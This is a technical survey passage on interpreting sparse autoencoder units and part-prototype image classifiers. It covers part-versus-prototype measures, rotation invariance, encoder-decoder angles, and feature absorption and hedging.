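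Nauta and Seifert warn that erasing part of an image may produce an image unlike any the network was trained on, and that the shape of the erased region can reveal the class. A deletion test also has to cover every instance of a part, because a tyre unit will still respond to a car's other tyres if only one is covered.

The size of what is added to an image also matters. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, pasted a second animal into photographs of cats and dogs, and the network recognised both animals. This shows that the network can recognise two whole objects in one image, but a network that used a template for each whole animal could do the same.

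### Overlap with human-drawn parts

Researchers can compare units with parts that people have marked in photographs. The most developed work of this kind is on part-prototype classifiers. These networks learn a set of vectors, compare each with every patch of an image, and classify the image by the best matches. Their designers call these vectors prototypes but want each one to represent a part, such as a beak or a wing, so a good "prototype" in this work is a part-like unit in the sense used here.

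The usual test data are CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with the centres of 15 body parts marked. Two scores are common:

- **Purity.** Take the ten images on which a unit scores highest, and cut out the best-matching patch of 32 × 32 pixels from each. Purity is the fraction of these patches that contain the centre of the same body part. *PIP-Net* uses this score and treats left and right eyes, for example, as the same part.
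- **Consistency.** Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, draw a box of 72 × 72 pixels around the point where a unit matches best, on every test image of the species it belongs to. The unit is consistent if the box contains the same part in at least 80% of them. The network's score is the percentage of its units that are consistent.

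The following table compares three older designs. Each consistency range covers five underlying image networks.

| Design | Purity (*PIP-Net*) | Consistency (Huang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 | 10.0–21.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | 15.1–31.6% |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 | 32.4–48.5% |

ProtoPNet, the first well-known network of this type, scores higher than ProtoPool on purity but lower on consistency. The two studies trained their own versions of the networks, which could explain some of the difference. The scores also measure different things. Purity covers only a unit's ten best images, while consistency covers all the test images of one species and allows few exceptions. A unit could therefore match the same body part in its ten best images but different parts in weaker matches.

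*PIP-Net*'s best version reached a purity of 0.93. On PartImageNet, a second data set with full outlines of the parts, it counted every patch where a unit was clearly active instead of the top ten, and the score was still 92%. This is good evidence that an image classifier can learn units that stay on one part. But newer designs don't always score high. *OPAL* (2026) came second in its own comparison with a consistency of 50.5.

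One can't infer these scores from a network's accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate part-prototype networks generally had more consistent units. But in *OPAL*, removing two mechanisms that tie units to particular places clearly lowered consistency without reducing accuracy.

Both scores have a serious weakness for telling parts from wholes. They use a fixed-size window, so a unit that responds to an entire bird but matches best near the head could pass as a head unit. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) also criticises the fixed window. Huang and colleagues' score also uses only images of the unit's own species. A unit for the wing of one kind of sparrow can be perfectly consistent without ever being active on another species, so the score doesn't measure whether the part recurs in different wholes.

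To detect whole-object templates, Schlinge and colleagues also measure how much of the whole object's outline a unit's highlighted region covers. Low coverage is supposed to mean that the unit focuses on a part. But they define the region as the 5% of pixels with the highest relevance, which limits the coverage. On the MNIST test image, 5% is 39 pixels, so even a perfect template could cover no more than 26% of the ink. A cut-off relative to the unit's peak relevance would avoid this limit.

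Human-drawn masks also limit what one can find. *PIP-Net* learned some units for colours, such as "anything bright blue", and for things like tree leaves. These units make sense to people but match no body part. The level of detail in the labels can also change which network looks best. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), ProtoPNet had the purest units when the labels gave only the general type of abnormality, such as a mass or a calcification, but PIP-Net had the purest when the labels were finer.

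Purity should be reported with its converse, "inverse purity", which Nauta and Seifert recommend. This older clustering measure measures whether all the patches that show a concept end up in the same cluster. If 90 of the 100 patches that activate a unit show wings, its purity is 0.9. But if the data contain 900 wing patches, the unit activates on only a tenth of them, and it may be a fragment of a part. Mencattini and colleagues observed this kind of fragmentation in SAEs on vision models.

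### Where the measures disagree

Here are the results for the three imagined units. The mask row counts every pixel that a decoder vector touches.

| Measure | Bar | Template | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer's sparseness | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reconstruction | 11% | 95% | 5% |
| Effective number of classes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective number of active units | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Effect of adding it to a 3 | A bar appears | A 7 appears on top | Misplaced changes |
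| Part of the digit's ink it covers | 11% | 80% | 33% |

The measures agree on the easy cases, the bar and the template. The tilt looks like a part by its share of the reconstruction and like a template by its classes and companions. Its sparseness and mask overlap fall in between, so it could be mistaken for a large part. Only the addition test shows that it is neither, because it adds neither a recognisable component nor a whole digit to other digits. Sorting units into two groups by a single measure will misclassify units like this one, and the choice of measure determines which group they are wrongly put in.

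### What happens when the axes are arbitrary

Hoyer's measure depends on which coordinates describe the vector. The vector (1, 0) has a sparseness of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a sparseness of 0.

Rotating an entire representation can change a unit's score without changing what the unit does. If we multiply every input x by an orthogonal matrix Q, which turns the space without stretching it, and multiply the SAE's encoder vectors, decoder vectors and bias b by Q as well, every dot product stays the same. Every activation and reconstruction error therefore stays the same too, but the numbers in the decoder vectors change. After a random rotation in 784 dimensions, any vector scores about 0.21, so the bar and the template would get practically the same score.

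This is only a thought experiment for images, because each pixel has a fixed place, but it is a real problem in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, and SAEs are commonly trained on this stream. *QuaRot* (2024) states a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues that one can rotate the stream without changing the model's output. The weights that write to the stream apply the rotation, and the weights that read from the stream undo the rotation before any non-linear step. *GLF-Q* (2026) uses the same construction for vision transformers.

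Layer normalisation needs extra care because it subtracts the average of all the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which they are all equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can move this subtraction into the neighbouring weights and then rotate the coordinates freely.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023) rotated all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream of a language model with 200 million parameters. The loss, about 3.02, hardly changed.

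But the same study found that the axes of trained models are not completely arbitrary. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. Elhage and colleagues tested for this using kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, which should be 3 if features point in random directions. It was far higher in the trained model, and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They provisionally attributed the effect to the optimiser, Adam, because it adjusts each coordinate separately. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the effect in a 12-million-parameter model and also attributed it to Adam.

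This exception doesn't make decoder sparseness a valid measure of parts. Elhage and colleagues found that models trained with a rotated stream performed just as well, so the special coordinates seem to be a side effect of training. In a model with such coordinates, a decoder vector may have a high sparseness score just because it points along one of them.

However, one can't freely rotate the neurons inside a layer, because the non-linear step acts on each one separately. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on such neurons. Hoyer's measure is meaningful there because it reflects how many neurons a unit draws on, but a part may still draw on many.

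### Which measures survive

A rotation doesn't change the other measures, because they depend on activations, on lengths and angles, or on how the output changes. Some of these measures transfer better than others.

Share of the reconstruction is the most fragile of these measures because it depends on length. Elhage and colleagues mention earlier findings of coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other, or 400 times larger once squared. A unit that reconstructs one such coordinate could supply most of the squared length without resembling a typical input. The effective number of active units has the same weakness.

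Share also depends on what counts as the whole, as with the image patches that show only a fish's fin. For photographs, one can calculate the share for both the patch and the whole image, but text has no obvious equivalent of the whole image.

The effective number of classes and the variety of companions depend only on when units are active, so they transfer easily where suitable labels exist. Mask overlap transfers to vision models if one can trace a unit's activation to a place in the image. Language has no natural counterpart to the outline of a wing, so someone would first have to mark the parts of a sentence or a meaning.

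Tests that add or remove a component transfer best, since they compare what the network does before and after the change. They also require the most resources and need inputs that differ in only one component, which are easy to make with synthetic digits but hard to make with ordinary text.

### Defining parts through the whole dictionary

All of these measures start from a single unit. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng and colleagues, starts from the dictionary instead. They call a set of unit-length directions, with at most k active on any input, a dictionary only if it meets a further condition. For some fixed γ > 0, every list of activations v with at most 2k non-zero entries must satisfy

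‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where B is the matrix of directions. This prevents two different sets of k activations from producing the same representation, since their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and B can't shrink it to zero. Atomic features are the features of the dictionary from which, by assumption, the network builds its representations. The uniqueness theorem described earlier justifies the name.

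The definition doesn't depend on the axes, because a rotation leaves every length in the condition unchanged. Its weakness is that nobody knows a real model's true dictionary. Peng and colleagues would count a feature as recovered if some SAE decoder vector points in nearly the same direction, or if some unit is active on nearly the same inputs. Without the true features, they can only compare SAEs with one another.

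Comparing SAEs trained on different data is useful for finding parts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the units had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. If a unit reappears in data where different things tend to occur together, it is less likely to be a composite like "sidewalktree". This is stronger evidence than a match between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same data, although a combination that is common in both collections would still produce a match.

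The theory allows for hierarchies of atomic features, so they are not necessarily the smallest pieces. For example, a unit for texts that begin with "ab" could be atomic even though it never occurs without the unit for "a". Leask and colleagues' second SAE reflects a stricter idea, in which a unit that is a sum of simpler directions doesn't count as basic.

### A defensible test

Each measure has its own false positives, so a convincing case that a unit is part-like has to combine several measures that fail in different ways. On held-out inputs, the unit should recur in different wholes and alongside different units, which rules out class templates. It should supply a limited share of most of those wholes. It should stay active when the rest of the input changes, which rules out templates that merely peak in one place. Adding the component to an input that lacked it should turn the unit on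 and leave the units for everything else unchanged. This last test rules out the tilt and also detects composite units that replace the units for their parts.

A prototype-like unit, by contrast, should supply most of the reconstruction on the inputs where it is active, and its activation should fall when any major component is missing. A unit that fits neither description, like the tilt, needs a third label.

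Where masks exist, they should cover both parts and whole objects, and the region assigned to a unit should be allowed to be as large as the whole object. Decoder sparseness can be evidence that a unit is part-like when the data are pixels, but it should not count as evidence in a residual stream. Whether a unit is a part can depend on the level of detail, so any claim that it is one should name the whole it belongs to.

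## Why do a unit's encoder and decoder point in different directions?

Rolfe and LeCun used the angle between a unit's encoder and decoder vectors to identify their digit prototypes. But a unit can have a large angle without being a prototype. Its encoder vector may be cancelling interference from other units, or a more specific unit may activate in its place on some inputs. The angle also depends on the training setup and the scale of the input's coordinates.

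*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder vector as reading from the network's activations and the decoder vector as writing to them, so the two need not point in the same direction.

### Cancelling interference

In the wet-grass example, the sprinkler unit has the decoder vector (1, 0) and the rain unit has (0.6, 0.8). With the encoder vector (0, 1.25), the rain unit doesn't respond to the sprinkler. This vector is about 37 degrees from the unit's decoder vector (a cosine similarity of 0.8). The sprinkler unit doesn't respond to rain when its encoder vector is (1, −0.75), which is also about 37 degrees from its decoder vector. Both units represent their true features correctly, so the angle here is a sign of good detection.

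Cancelling interference makes a unit more sensitive to noise. If a decoder vector has length 1 and should produce an activation of 1, an encoder vector at angle θ to it must have length 1/cos θ. At 37 degrees, that length is 1.25, so random noise in the input affects the activation 1.25 times as much as with an aligned encoder vector. The best angle therefore balances interference against noise.

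A standard result from linear regression gives this compromise. Suppose the input is x = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ plus noise, with everything measured from its average. Let C be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The linear detector w that predicts zᵢ with the smallest mean squared error satisfies

Cw = average of zᵢx

If the activations are uncorrelated with one another and with the noise, every term on the right averages to zero except the one for unit i. That leaves vᵢdᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance of zᵢ, so

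w = vᵢC⁻¹dᵢ

The best encoder vector is the decoder vector multiplied by the inverse covariance of the input. For the rain unit without noise, this again gives (0, 1.25). If both activations and the noise in each coordinate have a variance of one, the angle between the encoder and decoder drops from 37 to about 16 degrees.

The formula also shows that a small angle doesn't rule out interference. If three decoder vectors lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, with equally variable activations, their combined output varies equally in every direction. C is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so each encoder vector is parallel to its decoder vector. The overlaps between units are still ±0.5, and a linear detector can't remove them because there are more units than dimensions.

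The covariance depends on how the input is scaled, so stretching the input can change the angle between the encoder and decoder, although rotating it doesn't. The table shows what happens to the rain unit if we multiply the roof coordinate by ½ or 2 and adjust the encoder vector to keep every activation the same.

| Roof coordinate multiplied by | Decoder vector | Encoder vector | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
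| ½ | (0.6, 0.4) | (0, 2.5) | 56° |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 37° |
| 2 | (0.6, 1.6) | (0, 0.625) | 21° |

The unit detects the same thing in each row. Comparing angles between layers or models with differently scaled activations can therefore be misleading.

Whitening rescales activations so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. In whitened coordinates, the formula predicts that encoder and decoder vectors are parallel. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened the activations of two language models before training SAEs on them. For ReLU SAEs, whitening raised the average accuracy of single-unit probes from 0.757 to 0.812 but lowered the share of variance explained from 0.813 to 0.772. So scaling affects which units an SAE learns, as well as the angles between their encoder and decoder vectors.

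A trained SAE won't follow the formula exactly. Training minimises reconstruction error, not the error in each activation, and a threshold can remove weak interference without changing the encoder's direction. True features are also often correlated, so the best detector for one feature may use evidence for another. Still, Bricken and colleagues saw signs of this kind of cancellation in their language-model SAEs, where units with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors offset in ways that reduced confusion between them.

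### Feature absorption

Absorption can produce an equally large angle while making the units worse. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues demonstrated this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using a toy model whose true features they knew. The data had four features with orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. One general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the other three were present in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four units and an L1 penalty recovered them perfectly.

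The researchers then let one of the rarer features, still present in 5% of inputs, occur only with the general one, just as the word "short" always occurs with the property "starts with S". This time, the SAE merged the general feature's direction into the rarer feature's unit and stopped activating the general unit when both features were present.

The merger makes the code sparser and keeps the reconstruction perfect. With a separate unit for each feature, an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 of these two units are active per input. After the merger, the general unit is active only on the 20% of inputs that contain the general feature alone, so the average falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

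If g is the direction of the general feature and s is that of the specific one, the weights look like this:

| Unit | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, before absorption | g | g | 0° |
| Specific, before absorption | s | s | 0° |
| General, after absorption | g − s | g | 45° |
| Specific, after absorption | s | g + s | 45° |

The general unit's decoder vector is still correct, but its encoder vector now has a −s component that cancels the evidence for g whenever s is present. Someone who looked only at the unit's decoder vector, or only at its strongest activations, could easily miss this cancellation. The specific unit has a correct encoder vector but a mixed decoder vector.

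### Why sparsity favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. They let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with g − δs as the general unit's encoder vector and s + δg as the specific unit's decoder vector. When both features are present, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

which is correct for every δ. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is, the average L1 is

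p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ rises.

The proof overstates how much absorption lowers the average L1 for many SAEs, because it lets the specific unit's decoder vector grow longer as δ rises. If decoder vectors must have length one, the specific unit needs an activation of √(1 + δ²), and the average L1 becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. This still decreases as δ rises to 1, so the conclusion holds. In the toy model, though, full absorption lowers the average L1 from 0.30 to about 0.27 rather than 0.25.

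The proof compares only solutions of this form. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must satisfy. These conditions imply that no unit can be active only when another unit is active. Suppose a unit for "short" were active only alongside a unit for "starts with S". We could add a little of the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector for "short" and lower the "starts with S" unit's activation to match. The reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would fall, so the original dictionary wasn't optimal.

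Dorrell's argument assumes the best possible activations for each input, so a better encoder would not prevent absorption. That fits the earlier finding that matching pursuit made absorption worse on Gemma 2 2B. Dorrell also found that real SAEs met the conditions on their own training data but increasingly failed them on data sets less similar to it. This makes sense because two features that always occur together in one collection of text may occur separately in another.

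Training can also get stuck. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts can make absorption a partial minimum of the training loss. At a partial minimum, changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone doesn't lower the loss, even if changing both together would.

### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength, and a merged decoder vector can only add its two directions in a fixed ratio. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary, the general unit often stayed weakly active:

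| General feature | Specific feature | General unit | Specific unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific unit supplies about 0.78 of the general feature, and the general unit supplies the rest. If the general feature's strength is below 0.78, the general unit is silent. A test that counts only silent units would miss the two middle rows.

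Partial absorption also occurred in another experiment, where the hierarchy was imperfect because the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general unit's activation was 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when only the general feature was present.

Inputs that contain only the specific feature limit absorption. On these inputs, the mixed decoder vector wrongly adds some of the general feature, and the general unit can't subtract it because activations can't be negative. Let p₀₁ be the probability of these inputs and p₁₁ the probability of inputs that contain both features. A small amount of absorption δ lowers the penalty by about λp₁₁δ and raises the squared error by about p₀₁δ², so the best δ is roughly λp₁₁/(2p₀₁). Absorption should therefore increase with the penalty strength λ and with the ratio p₁₁/p₀₁.

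The toy model behaved this way in experiments described in an informal write-up. When both features were present, the general unit was weakly active at an L1 coefficient of 0.005 and silent after the researchers raised the coefficient to 0.02.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features and limited to an average of two active units per input. Their data averaged 2.14 active features per input, so the SAE couldn't give every active feature its own unit. Merging the general and specific features lowers the average to 1.90, which fits within the limit. We can't tell from this experiment whether absorption would also occur with a looser limit.

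Allowing too few active units can also make an SAE mix features that are correlated but not hierarchical. In a toy model from *Sparse but Wrong* with an average of 11 active features, an SAE with 11 active units learned all the features exactly. With 18 active units, many units were still correct, but with 5, mixing affected every unit.

### Mixed units with a small angle

Some units that mix features have encoder and decoder vectors that point in roughly the same direction. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a one-unit SAE on two features. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the specific one in a fifth of those. The unit learned the general direction plus about a quarter as much of the specific direction, and this mixture was roughly the same in the encoder and decoder.

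Squared error alone can explain this. If we ignore biases, the single direction that best reconstructs these inputs contains 0.24 of the specific feature for every 1 of the general feature. The paper calls this hedging, and it happens when an SAE has too few units for the features in its data. Absorption, by contrast, gets worse as an SAE gets wider.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single unit for a family such as fruit replaces separate units for apples, bananas and pears. In their model, each active member of the family contributes a shared direction v of length one, plus a direction of its own with length α. If k members are active, separate units reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of λk. A single family unit costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The family unit is therefore cheaper when

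λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.33 for four. The family unit can use v as both its encoder and decoder vector, so this kind of absorption doesn't require any angle between them.

Zhang and colleagues also report a median cosine of 0.94 between encoder and decoder, an angle of about 20 degrees, for the units they examined in SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160m. They take this as evidence that hedging doesn't explain their results. But hedging changes both vectors in the same way, so it is compatible with a high cosine.

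### Initialisation and weight penalties

Many SAEs start training with each unit's decoder vector equal to its encoder vector, so the angle between them is zero until training moves them apart. A unit that is rarely active gets few updates, so a small angle could be left over from initialisation.

Decoder vectors usually have a fixed length, as in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs. Another method leaves the length free and multiplies each activation's penalty by the length of its decoder vector. Dorrell shows that both methods have the same best solutions except for scale, so the choice shouldn't affect the angle between a unit's encoder and decoder unless training gets stuck at different suboptimal solutions.

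A penalty on the size of the weights is more likely to affect the angle θ between a unit's encoder and decoder. A unit that responds correctly to its own decoder vector needs an encoder vector of length 1/cos θ, so penalizing long encoder vectors also penalizes large angles. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports this effect for some units of an MNIST SAE trained with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the square of each weight. The units split into two groups by the cosine of this angle, one of which was a small group with closely aligned encoders and decoders.

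The results were less consistent on the language model Pythia-70M. With TopK, the penalty again produced a group of closely aligned units, but most of the other units died. In one comparison, the number of live units fell from 16,384 to 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook count a unit as alive only if its cosine is above 0.1, so the angle is part of their definition, although they say the exact cut-off makes little difference. With BatchTopK, the penalty generally lowered the cosines, which the argument about length doesn't explain.

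### Tied or separate weights?

Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, using the same vector for a unit's encoder and decoder, so the angle between the two is always zero. In the informal write-up of the toy model, tying the weights removed absorption, and the SAE recovered all four features. It also recovered every feature when the researchers represented ten features in nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

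Tying the weights prevents the hole in the toy model. A general unit with the encoder vector g gets the same score from g alone as from g + s, so no threshold can turn it off in one case and not the other. To create the hole, the encoder vector needs a −s component, and with tied weights the decoder vector would then have one too.

This reasoning applies to ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not to TopK. Suppose a tied TopK SAE with K = 1 has a general unit g and a merged unit (g + s)/√2. When only the general feature is present, the general unit scores 1 and the merged unit 0.71, so the general unit is active. When both features are present, the general unit scores 1 and the merged unit 1.41, so only the merged unit is active. The general unit is then inactive in exactly the cases where absorption would silence it, even though the angle between encoder and decoder is zero for both units. A small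 angle therefore does not rule out absorption in a TopK SAE.

Defenders of separate weights cite Bricken and colleagues' finding that separate encoder vectors reduce crosstalk between similar features. They also argue that tied SAEs produce much less sparse codes on real models, and that the units of untied SAEs are mostly interpretable. Chanin replied that a difference between a unit's encoder and decoder vectors doesn't prove that the difference is useful, because absorption also creates one. Extra sparsity isn't necessarily an improvement either, since a model may have true features active on many inputs, such as whether a word is a noun.

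The wet-grass example comes close to being a case in which separate weights find the right features and tied weights don't. No threshold lets a tied rain unit both ignore the sprinkler and detect light rain, but a separate encoder vector makes this possible. This supports using separate weights to detect features, but it doesn't show that training would find the correct decoder vectors.

The evidence from real networks is still thin. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses tied weights partly to prevent absorption, even though this may worsen reconstruction. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) compares tied and untied SAEs directly, though it doesn't measure absorption. It uses TopK SAEs with 64 units on 40 categories of images. Reconstruction error and anomaly detection were similar, but the tied SAEs averaged 0.05 dead units and the untied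 ones 11.43. Only the untied SAEs had biases, so tying may not account for the whole difference.

Another advantage of tying is that removing a unit's contribution never makes the input longer, provided the tied vectors have length one and there are no biases. An active unit then has the activation z = d·x, so subtracting its contribution zd lowers the squared length of the input by exactly z². With separate weights, the subtraction can make the input longer if the encoder responds strongly to an input that contains little of the decoder direction.

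Tying the encoder to the decoder doesn't prevent hedging, since a single tied unit in *Feature Hedging* still had its lowest loss when it mixed the two features. *Feature Hedging* instead tries to balance hedging against absorption in a Matryoshka SAE. Hedging adds components of the specific features to the general unit's encoder vector, while absorption subtracts them. In a toy model with three equally common specific features, giving the smaller nested dictionary a weight of 0.25 in the loss made the two effects nearly cancel. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight could balance the two effects for all three.

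The toy result on tying needs a direct test on a language model, comparing absorption in tied and untied SAEs with the same width and sparsity. Until then, the evidence for tied weights comes mainly from synthetic features. The main argument for separate weights is that they give sparser codes, but absorption can also make codes sparser.

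## Does encoder-decoder alignment show that a unit is interpretable?

The angle between a unit's encoder and decoder vectors is easy to compute from the SAE's weights alone. In Rolfe and LeCun's digit network, pen strokes had small angles and whole digits mostly had large ones. If small angles also marked interpretable units in language models, where nobody can view a decoder vector as an image, researchers could find those units without reading any text. The argument for using the angle this way is that aligned weights imply sparse coding, sparse coding implies parts, and parts are interpretable, but each of these steps has exceptions.

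### From aligned weights to interpretable units

Under ISTA, every encoder vector is parallel to its decoder vector, but ISTA also lets units inhibit one another. Rolfe and LeCun's network had a separate matrix for that inhibition, so its encoder vectors could stay aligned. An ordinary SAE has no such matrix, so apart from thresholds and TopK selection, it can correct for overlapping units only by turning their encoder vectors away from their decoder vectors. If all its units are aligned, it computes little more than ISTA's first step, before any explaining away has happened. That is enough if the decoder vectors are orthogonal, but in the wet-grass example they overlap, so the aligned rain unit responds to the sprinkler. A small angle between encoder and decoder vectors was therefore a sign of sparse coding in Rolfe and LeCun's network, but in an SAE it can mean that explaining away is missing.

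Sparse coding doesn't guarantee part-based units either, since it can favour composites. Some of these composites have well-aligned encoder and decoder weights, as in the hedging experiments. Hedging requires correlated features and an autoencoder with fewer units than there are true features. Chanin and colleagues think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models.

Being part-based does not make a unit more interpretable, even on digits, because a whole digit is at least as easy to name as a stroke. So even if a large angle between a unit's encoder and decoder weights reliably indicated a prototype, it would not show that people can't understand the unit.

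### Measured angles

Several groups have measured encoder-decoder alignment in SAEs trained on learned representations. In an early example, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) repeated Bricken and colleagues' work on another one-layer language model. The SAE had 16,384 units and took 2,048 neurons as input. Among units active on at least one in 10,000 tokens, the median encoder-decoder cosine was 0.5. The distribution had a large peak near 0.5 and a second near 0.75.

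*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar mean for SAEs trained on embeddings. Liu and Deng measured two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which cover the layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the broadest survey, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared families of SAEs trained on several language models.

| Source | SAEs | Reported value | Equivalent |
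|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | One-layer language model | Median cosine 0.5 | 60° |
| *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Embeddings | Mean cosine 0.57 | 55° |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma Scope, most layers | Mean cosine about 0.8 | 37° |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma Scope, early layers | Mean cosine about 0.55 | 57° |
| Liu and Deng | Llama Scope | Well below Gemma Scope | – |
| Zhang and Wang | Several families | Median angles of 24–50° | Cosines of 0.91–0.64 |

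Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the encoder and decoder vectors in Nanda's SAE, with a cosine of 0.5, are clearly related. But they are far from interchangeable, because only a quarter of the encoder vector's squared length lies along the decoder vector at that cosine, compared with 64% at a cosine of 0.8.

The table shows that large angles are common, but it can't show which factor affects them most. The studies used different models, layers and activation functions, and may have initialized their SAEs differently. The scale of the activations also affects the angle.

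### Why the digit cut-offs don't transfer

Rolfe and LeCun classify a unit as a part if the angle between its encoder and decoder is below 0.5 radians (a cosine above about 0.88), and as a prototype if the angle is above 0.7 radians (a cosine below about 0.76). In Nanda's SAE, at least half of the units he counted have a cosine of 0.5 or less, so this rule would label them prototypes. The second peak in the cosines, near 0.75, also falls just within the prototype range.

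For Gemma Scope, the usual mean of 0.8 falls between the cut-offs, while the early-layer mean is well inside the prototype range. The result is even odder for the survey by Zhang and Wang, where at least half the units would count as parts in an SAE family with a median of 24 degrees, and at least half would count as prototypes in one with a median of 50 degrees. The SAE family would then determine the label without any check of what a unit does.

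Many of these labels would be wrong. A prototype-like unit should supply most of the reconstruction, so usually only one would be active on a given input. An SAE that activates dozens of units per input could consist largely of prototypes only if most of those prototypes were rarely active. The units that Nanda describes don't look like prototypes. Six of the first eight he examined seemed interpretable, and his examples include a unit for title case, one for phrases such as "and I", and one for the token "though". Each represents one property of a text, and the same text can have other properties too.

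Calibrating new cut-offs for each SAE would require already knowing which units are prototypes, which is what the angle was supposed to reveal.

### Is a large angle normal or a symptom?

Nanda argues that the encoder and decoder vectors should differ because the decoder vector represents a feature's contribution to the activations, while the encoder vector has to detect the feature despite interference from similar ones. He takes the median of 0.5 as evidence that the weights should not be tied. Zhang and Wang also call the mismatch "natural and necessary".

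Their explanation starts from the observation that a language model's activations cluster around a mean direction. An encoder vector pointing along that direction would activate its unit on nearly every input, so encoder vectors must be almost orthogonal to it for units to activate sparsely. The median angles to the mean direction were 88–93 degrees for encoder vectors and 90–94 degrees for decoder vectors.

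If both vectors are nearly orthogonal to the mean, their components along it change the cosine between them by less than 0.01, so the mismatch of 24–50 degrees must come almost entirely from other directions. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal to the mean.

Interference between similar units is a better candidate explanation for low encoder-decoder alignment. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, units whose decoder vectors had a close neighbour tended to have less similar encoder and decoder vectors. We would expect this if encoder vectors differ from their decoder vectors in ways that reduce the units' responses to neighbouring features.

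Absorption would also produce this correlation. In the earlier example, it raised the cosine between the two units' decoder vectors from 0 to 0.71 and gave both units an encoder-decoder angle of 45 degrees. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether the encoder vectors are correcting for overlap that was already there or whether absorption created the overlap.

Labelled inputs can separate the two explanations. One could score inputs with each decoder vector and collect those that score high but don't activate the unit. A rain unit should not activate on a morning when the sprinkler ran but it didn't rain, whereas a "starts with S" unit that doesn't activate on "short" has missed a real example. The angle can be the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether a unit is a good detector or misses real examples.

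### Reading the two vectors separately

Liu and Deng interpret a unit by comparing its encoder and decoder vectors with the language model's weights. They take dot products between the encoder vector and the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens tend to activate the unit. They compare the decoder vector with the unembedding, the matrix that turns the model's final state into scores for the next token, to see which next tokens the unit makes more likely.

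They call a unit semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Labels from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was given only the token lists, closely matched theirs. With the decoder vector, about 24% of the units for Gemma 2 2B and about 26% for Gemma 2 9B met the criteria.

The share of units that pass depends on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median values of one layer. In the smaller model, 50% of units pass with looser thresholds at the 25th percentile, and 10% pass with stricter ones at the 75th. The test is also narrow. A unit for sarcasm would probably fail it, because such a unit need not promote any particular group of words.

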